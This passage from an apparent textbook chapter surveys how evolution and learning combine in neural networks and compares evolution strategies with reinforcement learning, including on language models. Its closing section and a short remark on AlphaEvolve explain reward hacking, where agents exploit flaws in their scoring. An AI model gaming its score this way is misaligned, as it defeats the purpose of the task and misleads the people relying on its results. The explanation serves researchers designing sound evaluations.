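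Fontanari and Santos therefore repeated the simulation many times and let it run much longer. The fully correct genome took over the population in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. In the other runs, an open or wrong gene spread to every agent at some position in the genome and could not be replaced, because the model has no mutation. They estimated that the chance of success would be about 9 in 100 million if guessing brought no benefit.

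That difference overstates the benefit of learning. The tiny figure applies to a population that starts with only a quarter of its genes right and half open, which makes little sense for agents that cannot learn. If a non-learning population starts with half its genes right and half wrong, the formula that Fontanari and Santos fitted to their results gives a chance of about 14%, almost as high as with learning. They also found that learning lowers the odds if open genes are rare at the start. However, learning does produce working agents long before any genome is completely right.

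When learning is easy, learned skills can take longer to become inborn. Fontanari and Santos calculated that the right genome would have been most likely to take over with about 2⁸ = 256 guesses per life, rather than the 1,000 used. With fewer guesses, agents with many open genes fail more often, so having the right genes matters more. Similarly, Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found that networks that learned to recognise patterns evolved fastest with a moderate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

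The 1987 model is also limited because its agents learn by pure guessing, its environment never changes, and learning adjusts the same connections as evolution, towards the same goal. Nolfi and Floreano describe an experiment that relaxes two of these conditions. Simulated animals evolved to find food, and the 20 best of each 100 became parents. During their lives, they used backpropagation to learn a different task, predicting what their sensors would register next. Offspring inherited their parent's original weights with a few mutations, but none of the learned changes. Populations that learned to predict still became better at finding food than populations that did not learn.

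One explanation is that any further learning tends to repair weights that mutation has damaged. To test this, the researchers took animals that had evolved without learning and let them learn to predict for the first time. These animals became worse at finding food, so the benefit seems to come from selection, which had favoured starting weights from which learning to predict also happened to improve foraging.

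### Inheriting what to want

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), David Ackley and Michael Littman used neither a fitness score, as the food-finding task had, nor correct answers, as the prediction task had. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Agents reproduced if they ate enough and died if they ran out of energy or health.

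Each agent inherited two networks. An evaluation network rated the agent's current situation and stayed fixed for life. An action network chose where to move and learned from those ratings. Learning made an action more likely if it led to a better-rated situation, and less likely otherwise. Evolution could therefore shape what the agent learned to pursue, which might not be exactly what helped it survive.

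Populations that combined learning and evolution outlived those with only one of them. Ackley and Littman saw signs of the Baldwin effect in one long-lived population. They also saw an effect they called shielding, in which agents that inherited good actions had little left to learn. These agents could survive with a bad evaluation network, so selection no longer removed the fault.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out many of its settings. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each version. It also tried agents that used a short list of soft if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the population died out, with trials stopped at 2,000 steps.

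| Agents | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

The combination did best with both kinds of policy, as in the original study. But adding evolution to a learning neural network gained only about 60 steps, while changing to if-then rules gained about 200. Neural agents with evolution alone did worse than agents with fixed random weights, and even worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The 2,000-step limit may be part of the reason, because it leaves little time for evolution. In the original study, the Baldwin effect and shielding appeared over millions of steps.

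### How much skill fits in a genome

Biology suggests that inheritance can do much more than it did in those short trials. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, and this structure lets them learn the rest from few examples.

But the genome cannot list every connection in the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Because of this limit, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, the genome has to hold compact rules for building a brain.

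Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000, so it has a million weights. Ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, so the genome network needs 20 inputs for a pair. With 30 hidden neurons and one output, it has 661 adjustable numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than the layer.

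The genome network is too small to store a million unrelated weights, so it has to capture patterns that repeat. An inner loop trains the large network, as in an animal's life, and an outer loop adjusts the genome network, as evolution would. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any training, the networks built from these genomes could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. The compression also made new tasks easier to learn on the more complex problems, but not on simple ones. These results don't show how quickly mutation and selection would find such a genome.

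A genome can be smaller still if it leaves the weights entirely to learning. Nolfi and Floreano describe a wheeled robot with 27 connections and a genome of 162 bits, six for each connection. The six bits specified the connection's learning rule, its learning rate, whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron, and whether it set the direction of a wheel or only adjusted the wheel's speed, but not the connection's strength. Each robot started life with small random weights. The best ones needed fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving to learn to drive around without getting stuck against walls.

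However, part of this skill was inborn. One robot always began by backing up until it found an object, then turned right until its sensors picked up a wall. These simple movements brought it into situations where its learning rules could work.

### Copying the learned weights as well

In all these examples, offspring start from their parents' genome and have to learn again. Animals cannot write what they learn back into their genes, but a computer program can if the genome is simply the set of weights, because it only has to copy the learned weights. Passing on what was learned in this way is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Turney notes that it is often impractical when learning turns a compact genome into something quite different, because nobody knows which genome would have produced the learned result.

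Population-based training combines evolution with learning during an agent's life. Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) because RL results often depend on settings such as the learning rate, and the best values may change during training. Without it, engineers would have to run the whole training many times with different fixed values.

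Suppose 20 agents learn the same game by RL, each with its own learning rate. After a while, the program compares their recent scores. The four worst agents each copy the weights and settings of one of the four best, then multiply the copied learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. All 20 then go on learning until the next comparison. If a lower learning rate helps late in training, agents with lower rates will score better and others will copy them. Three reductions roughly halve the rate. The method thus finds a schedule for the settings in a single training run, although that run needs 20 agents.

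In this approach, gradient updates make most of the changes to the weights, while evolution selects the training settings and stops runs that go badly. Selection is based on current scores rather than final ones, so it favors short-term gains. For example, lowering the learning rate often raises scores quickly because it reduces random changes in the weights, so a population can lower it too early and then make little further progress.

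The copied settings can include the agents' rewards. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), agents played games in which selfish behaviour hurts the group. Five policies shared one evolved reward network. The program copied policies according to each agent's own score, but selected reward networks by the group's total score. Evolution could therefore favour rewards that made agents cooperate, even though the policies competed with each other.

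DeepMind used a population differently for AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that the agents first learned from recordings of human games by supervised learning, then improved by RL against a league of other agents. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that plays only against its latest version may learn to beat that version and forget how to beat an earlier one.

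The league therefore kept frozen copies of past agents as opponents. The main agents played more often against the opponents they lost to most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Some exploiters were reset to the weights learned from human games after their copies had joined the league. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Selection in this outer loop mainly determined which opponents an agent met, rather than replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones as population-based training does.

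### Evolving the learning rule

Evolution can also design the rule RL uses to update the weights. Popular RL methods limit how much one update can change the policy, because the data come from the old policy and may not show how well a very different one would perform. Researchers have usually designed these limits by hand.

Chris Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, replaced the limit with a small neural network and evolved its weights with ES. They scored each candidate rule by training an agent with it on a simulated robot task and measuring how well the agent did. Each fitness score therefore requires a complete training run, which is practical only with very fast simulators. They then studied the evolved network and wrote down a short formula that behaved much like it. The formula worked well on tasks that were not used to discover it, and engineers can use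 it without any evolution.

Later work keeps the two loops but uses gradients in both. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, let many agents learn in many environments and used backpropagation to improve the learning rule the agents shared. This rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked in games not used during discovery. Evolution seems not to have been essential here, because the program could calculate how a change to the rule affects later learning.

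### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random mutation works badly on computer code, because a random change to a line usually gives a program that doesn't run. A language model can propose changes that make sense, and selection can keep the ones that help.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works on this principle. According to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores any program. The system then repeats a cycle:

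1. Ask a language model for changes to an existing program.
2. Run the new program and score it.
3. Use the scores to decide which programs to develop further.

A run can take several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Scores usually rise fast at first and then slowly. Users have to write the scoring function carefully, because some programs raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the function.

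Evolution can produce a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. One problem is to find how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one in a space with many dimensions. The system did better when it evolved a program that searched for arrangements within a time limit than when it tried to write down an arrangement directly. Other researchers evolve controllers. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write control programs, which people can read and check more easily than a neural network.

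GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), introduced by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, evolves the written instructions given to a language model. After the model attempts some problems, a language model reads a record of the attempts, including any error messages, writes a diagnosis of what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.

GEPA can keep a version of the instructions even if another version has a better average score. Suppose version A solves problems 1 and 2, version B solves only problem 1, and version C solves only problem 3. GEPA drops B because A also solves problem 1. It keeps C because no other version solves problem 3, and something in C may later help to improve A. This is similar to how MAP-Elites keeps the best agent of each type, but GEPA uses problems instead of types.

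Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GEPA scored up to 20 percentage points higher and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. One likely reason is that it gets more information from each attempt. If an answer fails because a date is in the wrong format, GRPO receives only a low score, while GEPA can read the error message and add a rule about dates to the prompt. However, GEPA can only bring out abilities that the model already has, whereas GRPO changes the model's weights and can keep improving it with more attempts. The comparison is therefore most informative about training with few attempts.

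### Evolving a robot's program

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to robots. Its method, Robotics Harness Optimization, evolves a whole folder of program files that controls a simulated robot arm. The program calls ready-made tools that recognise objects, plan grasps and move the arm.

A mutation in RHO is a complete work session by a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. The agent receives a parent program and a record of that program's failures. It can change several files, try the program in the simulator, read error messages and compare images from before and after an attempt. When it finishes, RHO runs the new program on at most two or so training tasks at a time. If the program beats its parent, RHO runs it on a larger set of tests. Like GEPA, RHO keeps a program as long as it is best at something.

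RHO therefore also has two loops. The coding agent improves a program by trial and error within a session, and the next generation inherits the improved program, as in population-based training. The finished robot no longer learns, and it doesn't need a language model to rewrite its code while it works.

The main test used seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object from one arm to another, with 100 trials each. RHO used ten trials of each task during training. Its best program succeeded in 70.0% of all trials. The best earlier system reached 68.29%, but it called a language model up to 66 times per trial and scored 24% when it had to write its program in a single attempt. The success of RHO's program varied widely by task. It wiped up a spill in all 100 trials and lifted a cube in 98, but fitted a nut only once.

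To find out whether evolution was needed, Elmaaroufi and colleagues also gave coding agents a single session of unlimited length. For three of the language models, they report results both from a single session and from evolution with free choice of program design:

| Language model | Single session | With evolution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.4% | 35.0% |

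Each model did much better with evolution. The paper concludes that evolution is necessary to close the gap, but the budgets were very different. The single GPT-5.5 session cost about $3, while the evolutionary run cost about $2,800. A longer time limit would not have helped, because the agents chose to stop before they had to. Telling the same agent to keep improving one program, without a population, might have helped.

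Elmaaroufi and colleagues argue that a population mattered because the winning program came from one of the few productive branches in its family tree. A search that always followed the current best program could have missed it. This is plausible, but the family tree of one successful run cannot show how often such a search would fail.

The results in the table also depend heavily on the language model. With evolution, the smallest model reached only half the best model's score, and not much more than the best model reached in a single session. These models had learned to write code through supervised learning and RL before RHO began selecting programs, whereas a genetic algorithm with random initial weights lacks this prior training. The success of RHO, GEPA or AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence that selection works when a skilled model proposes the changes, but it is only weak evidence about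 how well selection works with random mutations.

In some newer systems, even more of the skill comes from earlier training. *RoboArchitect* (2026) evolves code that uses a neural network already trained to control a robot. The network's weights stay frozen, and the evolved code determines when to use the network and when to command the robot directly. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) measured how often evolved code of this kind called such a network in the episodes it solved. It did so every time on one standard set of tasks but only 11.3% of the time on another, so the share of the work that the evolved code does itself varies widely. Longer evolution made little difference to average success, which was 76.4% after 8 rounds, 77.6% after 16 and 77.1% after 32.

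## Comparing the methods on skill, data and cost

Suppose an RL method teaches a controller to balance the pole in 1,000 episodes, while ES needs 3,000. If the cart is real, RL is clearly the better choice. But RL also runs backpropagation and trains a value function, which can triple the computation per episode, so in a simulator the two methods may need the same total computation. And if ES spreads its episodes over 100 computers while RL runs on one, ES will finish long before RL.

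### What to hold equal

Experimenters can rarely give every method the same number of trials, amount of computation and elapsed time, because the methods do different amounts of computation per trial and some are easier to spread over many machines. They have to fix one of these and report the other two.

A difference in tuning effort, starting model or test conditions can be enough to make one method look better than another. Suppose that accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will then typically be about 3 points above the average run, even if the settings that changed between runs made no difference. A researcher who tries ten settings for one method and one for the other therefore gives the first method an advantage of about 3 points.

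### Games and simulated robots

*Comparing Evolutionary and Temporal Difference Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Whiteson and Stone, 2006) was one of the first careful comparisons. It tested NEAT, an evolutionary method, against Sarsa, a temporal-difference RL method that updates the value of each action from the value of the next one. The task was Keepaway, in which one team of simulated robot footballers tries to keep the ball from another. NEAT found better policies but needed more trials, so the better method could depend on when training stopped.

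The ranking also depended on sensor noise and chance. Sarsa learned better policies than NEAT when the players could observe everything accurately, and NEAT learned faster than Sarsa when the researchers removed chance from the game. Whiteson, Taylor and Stone later confirmed both effects in Keepaway and in a second task, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Sensor noise hurts Sarsa more because Sarsa learns from each observation in turn, while randomness in the game slows NEAT more because a lucky score can cause it to select a worse policy.

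Salimans and colleagues compared ES with A3C, an RL method that learns both a policy and a value function, on 51 Atari games. ES played a billion frames of each game, while the published A3C results used 320 million. The total computation was about the same, because ES needs about a third as much per frame. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. If each method were equally likely to win each game, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final scores on most games. But with 720 processors, ES took an hour per game, while A3C took a day.

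In the best-known result from the same work, ES trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On a single 18-core machine, ES took about 11 hours, roughly as long as RL. The total was about 200 core-hours on the single machine and 240 on the larger system, so the speedup came from ES's efficient use of more cores.

Salimans and colleagues also compared ES with TRPO, an RL method that limits how far each update can change the policy, on controlling bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They measured how many steps each method needed to make a given share of the progress that TRPO made in 5 million steps. The table gives the ratio of ES steps to TRPO steps, so a ratio below 1 means ES needed fewer steps.

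| Simulated body | 25% of the progress | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 7.88 |

On the two-legged walker, ES needed less than half as much data as TRPO to make the first quarter of the progress, but nearly eight times as much to make all of it. Which method looked more data-efficient therefore depended on how long the researcher trained them.

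The genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* had a similarly mixed record. On 13 Atari games, A3C had the best score on four, and ES, the GA and DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) on three each. Four of the games show how widely the scores varied:

| | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
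| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

DQN used a fifth as much data as the GA but took 7 to 10 days to train, while the GA took about 4 hours on one powerful desktop computer. On the simulated humanoid, however, the GA took about 15 times longer than ES and performed slightly worse.

Random search, which generates networks at random and keeps the best, beat DQN on three of the 13 games, ES on three and A3C on six. One random network played Frostbite by jumping back and forth across moving ice floes 17 times to build an igloo and then walking straight into it. Its median score over 200 test episodes was 3,170, so its success was not due to one lucky game. Such and colleagues point out that some of these games may be easier than the poor scores of well-known RL methods had suggested. Beating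 RL on these games is therefore weak evidence that evolution is a powerful search method.

The test conditions also differed slightly. The A3C scores came from episodes that started at points taken from human play, while the other agents started after a short random delay, as they had in training. Such and colleagues also chose the GA's settings from 36 combinations by testing them on six of the 13 games they reported.

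The 2017 studies showed that evolution could compete with the standard RL of the time on networks with millions of weights. Such and colleagues deliberately used the original DQN, although Rainbow had already combined several improvements to it. RL has improved a great deal since then, and in 2025 Oh and colleagues reported a machine-discovered learning rule that beat hand-designed RL rules on Atari. A win over DQN or A3C therefore doesn't show that evolution beats RL in general. An engineer with a control task should try a current RL method first when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

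### When correct answers are available

Evolution faces much stronger competition in supervised learning. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used ES to train a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They measured how closely the ES update matched the gradient from backpropagation, and used this to predict how well ES would do with different population sizes. ES reached 99% accuracy, higher than any previous evolutionary method, but ordinary gradient descent reaches that easily.

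Most of the difference comes from the amount of computation per update. Backpropagation takes about three times as much computation as running a batch of images through the network once, and it gives the exact gradient for that batch. ES experiments of that period used 10,000 or more perturbations per update. Testing 10,000 on the same batch takes 10,000 runs through the network, over 3,000 times the computation of backpropagation. The resulting update is also much noisier. The network had about three million weights, so by the formula from Dailey and colleagues' analysis, the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is about √(3,000,000 / 10,000), or 17, times as long as the part along it.

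Selection does not make up for this by finding a better direction. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that evolving a network through very small mutations is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The noise averages out over many runs, leaving gradient descent. Evolution with small mutations therefore needs many trials to approximate a direction that backpropagation calculates directly. The same disadvantage appeared when EGGROLL needed a lot of computation to train a language model from scratch.

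The gap is smaller in RL problems because RL has to estimate the gradient from trials too.

### Countdown in three studies

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown has become a common test for comparing ES with RL on language models. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Three groups have compared ES with GRPO on it, and they disagree about which is better.

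| Study | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 ES updates | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 75.1% | 74.5% |
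| Hoy and colleagues, 300 ES updates | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6% | 74.5% |

ES did best on all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested, but the size of its lead depended on which RL software they used. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, solved 14.4% of the test puzzles when trained with ES and 0.5% when trained with their first version of GRPO. When they ran GRPO again with VERL, a widely used RL library, the model solved 13.0%.

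The two versions also used different settings. For instance, the first compared 30 answers to each puzzle and the second compared 8, so the improvement did not come from the code alone. The second version did worse on the largest Llama model, scoring 46.9% against 51.3% for the first. Across all seven models, ES led the best of the original RL baselines by about 14 points on average. After Qiu and colleagues added two VERL baselines, GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO, its average lead over the best baseline fell to about 7 points.

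Part of what remains may be luck. If a model solves a share p of n test puzzles, the choice of puzzles alone gives its score a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Qiu and colleagues used 2,000 test puzzles. At scores around 14%, the standard error is 0.8 points for one score and about 1.1 points for the difference between two. Evolution's 1.4-point lead over GRPO on the smallest model could therefore be due to the choice of puzzles, but its 9.5-point lead on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model is far too large for that.

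But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that GRPO did better than ES on the same model. They used Qiu and colleagues' ES code and VERL's version of GRPO. They suggest the disagreement may come from the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation method.

The GRPO implementation cannot fully explain the Qwen results, because the ES score also rose, by 16 points, with the same ES code. Something that affected both methods must also have changed. One known difference is that Abdi and colleagues reported each run's highest validation accuracy, while Qiu and colleagues tested ES after a fixed 500 updates. Reporting the peak raises every score a little, but it seems unlikely to add 16 points. On the Llama model, the two groups' ES scores are nearly the same, while GRPO scored 14.9% in one study and 37.6% in the other,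 so the quality of the GRPO run probably determined which method scored higher.

Tuning effort is hard to compare in these studies. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for ES on all seven models. For the original RL baselines, they tried four combinations of learning rate and penalty for drifting from the starting model's output probabilities on each model. They argue that this favoured RL. It did for those baselines, but the stronger VERL baselines ran with default settings. Still, ES worked on all seven models with the same settings, which is useful because testing each additional setting requires another training run.

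All three groups trained on 200 puzzles. If every candidate in Qiu and colleagues' runs answered all 200, 500 updates with 30 candidates produced 3 million answers, or 15,000 per puzzle. They gave RL the same total. The comparison therefore tests how well each method learns from repeated use of a small set of problems. The ranking could differ with thousands of fresh problems, which would give GRPO more variety to learn from.

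### Training length and mathematics

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned both ES and GRPO, then varied the length of ES training. On a set of chemistry questions, ES scored 68.1% after 100 updates, well below GRPO's 74.9%, but reached 76.5% after 300. Which method scored higher therefore depended on how long ES was trained, though its final lead of 1.6 points is within the range of chance for 2,000 questions. When the researchers trained one model on several tasks in turn, the longer ES run also did more damage to skills from earlier tasks.

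On the other three tasks, ES was already slightly ahead after 100 updates. Its largest lead was in mathematics, where it scored 72.4% against 68.8%. That test had only 500 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

Abdi and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. GRPO beat ES in seven of their eight comparisons, including by 3 to 4 points on the MATH problem set with both models. ES won only on school mathematics with the Llama model. The methods were nearly tied in *ESSAM*, which adds a step to ES that favours weights when nearby weights also score well. Averaged over several models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, this version of ES scored 78.27%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%. (PPO is an RL method that usually trains a value function alongside the policy.) The test has 1,319 problems, so ES and GRPO differed by about one problem per model.

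Qiu and colleagues also used ES to train a seven-billion-weight model on harder mathematics and compared it with three published RL models. They fairly describe the results as competitive, but this comparison was less controlled than their Countdown test. One of the RL models had learned from a different set of problems. ES also started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, while the paper describes the RL models only as trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unclear whether all the methods started from equally capable models.

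The choice of which saved model to report also affects the scores. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they followed a common practice and selected ES models partly by their average score on the test problems. They chose one model after 336 updates for its high average, and another after 192 because it did best on MATH-500, one of the tests. A third came from 160 updates followed by ten smaller ones. Choosing the best of many saved models by their scores on the test itself makes some luck look like skill. The effect can be large on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, because one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

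Their other results show that ES can improve a model, but not how it compares with RL, because neither experiment included an RL run under the same conditions. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, ES raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5%. On small Sudoku puzzles, it raised a three-billion-weight model's score from about 2% to over 65%.

### Agents that take many steps

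In theory, ES should do better relative to RL as episodes get longer, because the noise in a simple RL estimate grows with every action. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic ESOpt* with a language model that fills in one Sudoku cell per turn and receives a reward only if it completes the whole puzzle. The puzzles had 5, 10 or 15 empty cells, so solving one took at least that many turns. The table gives the share of test puzzles that a Qwen3.5 model with four billion weights solved.

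| Training | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, less varied answers | 80.2% | 44.8% | 30.2% |
| GRPO, more varied answers | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| ES, fixed noise scale | 85.4% | 55.2% | 42.7% |
| ES, shrinking noise scale | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best on the shortest puzzles, GRPO on the medium ones and ES on the longest. On the longest puzzles, PPO's value function never learned to make useful predictions from the rare final rewards, and PPO left the model worse than before training. The GRPO agent often ran up to the limit of 45 turns. The ES agent ended with an average of 15.4 turns, close to the minimum.

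This order fits the theory, but ES's lead on the longest puzzles is uncertain. Each test used only 32 puzzles, so the 12.5-point lead over GRPO amounts to four puzzles. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a single score is about 9 points. Zheng and colleagues report smaller standard deviations, around 2.5 points, but these come from repeating the evaluation three times. They measure how much a trained model's score varies on the same puzzles and don't include variation from using other puzzles or repeating the training.

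Most of the lead also came from changing the noise scale during training. With a fixed scale, ES was only 2 points ahead of the better GRPO run. Zheng and colleagues instead reduce the noise gradually according to

noise = final + (initial − final) × (1 + cos(πt / T)) / 2

where t is the current update and T the total number. The noise starts at its initial value, is midway between the two values halfway through training, and ends at the final value. This lets ES search widely early on and make finer adjustments later. Reducing the noise all the way to zero cut the result on the longest puzzles to 28.1%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Salimans and colleagues had found no benefit from adjusting the scale on their much smaller networks.

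The two GRPO rows differ only in how varied the model's answers were during training. Changing this setting raised GRPO's score on the medium puzzles by 23 points, from well below ES to above it. If only the first setting had been tested, ES would have appeared to win on these 10-cell puzzles as well as on the 15-cell ones.

For the longest puzzles, ES took 9.4 hours and GRPO took 19, although both used similar amounts of computation on the same four GPUs. ES also needed only 8.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 58.9 for GRPO. However, ES ran 32 attempts per update, while GRPO ran 8. The extra attempts hardly matter when the environment is a Sudoku program, but they matter a great deal if each one sends a request to a slow website or occupies a real robot.

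Evolution strategies (ES) may let an engineer with one GPU fit a larger model into memory, but training it may still take a very long time. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the high number of GPU-hours as the main obstacle to using ES on agents when only a few GPUs are available, and proposes evolving separate parts of the model's weights to reduce that number.

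Zheng and colleagues also trained models to use tools. Using about half as much computation as GRPO, ES scored 76.8% on 100 mathematics problems, compared with 68.8% for GRPO and 63.0% before training. On 100 questions about scanned documents, ES scored 52.5%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO and 40.3% before training.

The study's largest experiment used an agent with 27 billion weights that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding a product or changing a setting. ES raised its success rate on 165 tasks from 29.5% to 36.2%, or about 11 more tasks. The experiment shows that ES can train a model of this size on four GPUs. RL on all the weights would not have fitted on the same hardware, so the study has no RL result for comparison. It is unknown whether RL on a small part of the weights would have done as well.

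### One answer or several

All the accuracy figures so far count how often a single answer is right. For some uses, the better measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, A solves 60% and B solves 50%. With eight attempts, A still solves 60%, but B solves 99.6%. A user who can check the answers, for example by running a program's tests, should prefer B.

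ES seems to have an advantage on this measure. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with ES solve a broader range of problems than those trained with GRPO, and proposes combining the two methods. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, GRPO raised the average score for a single attempt from 55.8% to 58.3%, but the number of problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts fell from 26 to 23. With ES, the average rose to 70.8% and the number solved rose to 29. These differences of three problems are small, but the single-attempt average alone would not have shown GRPO's loss.

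### Checking a claimed win

These checks catch most of the problems above:

1. Find out which costs the researchers held equal, and convert the others into the cost that matters for your own project. For a real robot, that is trials. For a rented GPU, it is hours.
2. Look up the losing method's score in another study with the same model. If someone else got far more out of it, the comparison may have caught a bad run or a bad implementation.
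3. Count how many settings each method got to try, and check whether the strongest rival was among the methods that the researchers tuned.
4. Check that both methods began with the same weights and trained on the same problems.
5. Multiply the lead by the number of test problems. A lead of four puzzles out of 32 needs a second test.
6. Find out what the error bars measure. Repeated tests of one trained model say nothing about how much a new training run would vary.
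7. See who chose the saved model, and on what data. If the choice used the test problems, expect a lower score on new ones.
8. Read the learning curves as well as the final scores, and note whether the loser was still improving.
9. Include the untrained model and, for small control tasks, random search. If either comes close to the winner, the task cannot tell the methods apart.
10. Choose the measure that matches the intended use, such as one answer for a chatbot and several for a program whose output a test can check.

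## Checking whether the agent exploits its score

The comparisons so far used agents' scores without checking how the agents achieved them. An agent can score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which researchers call reward hacking. Any method that learns from a score, including evolution, can produce reward hacking.

### Why a search for high scores finds loopholes

Suppose the pole controller trains in a faulty simulator where the pole stays up by itself whenever the cart is pressed against the end of the track. A controller that drives the cart there and keeps it there scores the full 500 steps, the same as one that balances the pole. A genetic algorithm selects controllers only by their scores, so it won't favor the one that balances the pole.

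Evolution may well find a controller that exploits the score before it finds one that balances the pole. If 1 in 50 random controllers exploits the score by parking the cart and 1 in 1,000 balances the pole, a starting population of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one that parks and only a 10% chance of containing one that balances. With 20 survivors per generation and four offspring each, one parking controller becomes about five after one generation and 25 after two, as long as mutation doesn't break the trick. Its descendants then fill all 20 parent places.

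*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A score reduces the many things a designer wants to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same mark. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives a valid proof and a made-up argument equal credit if both end with the right number. Early in training, a higher score usually means better work. Harder optimisation then pushes the agent towards unusual behaviours that the score wasn't designed for. A higher score may not mean better work there, so a better search method makes a flawed score more dangerous.

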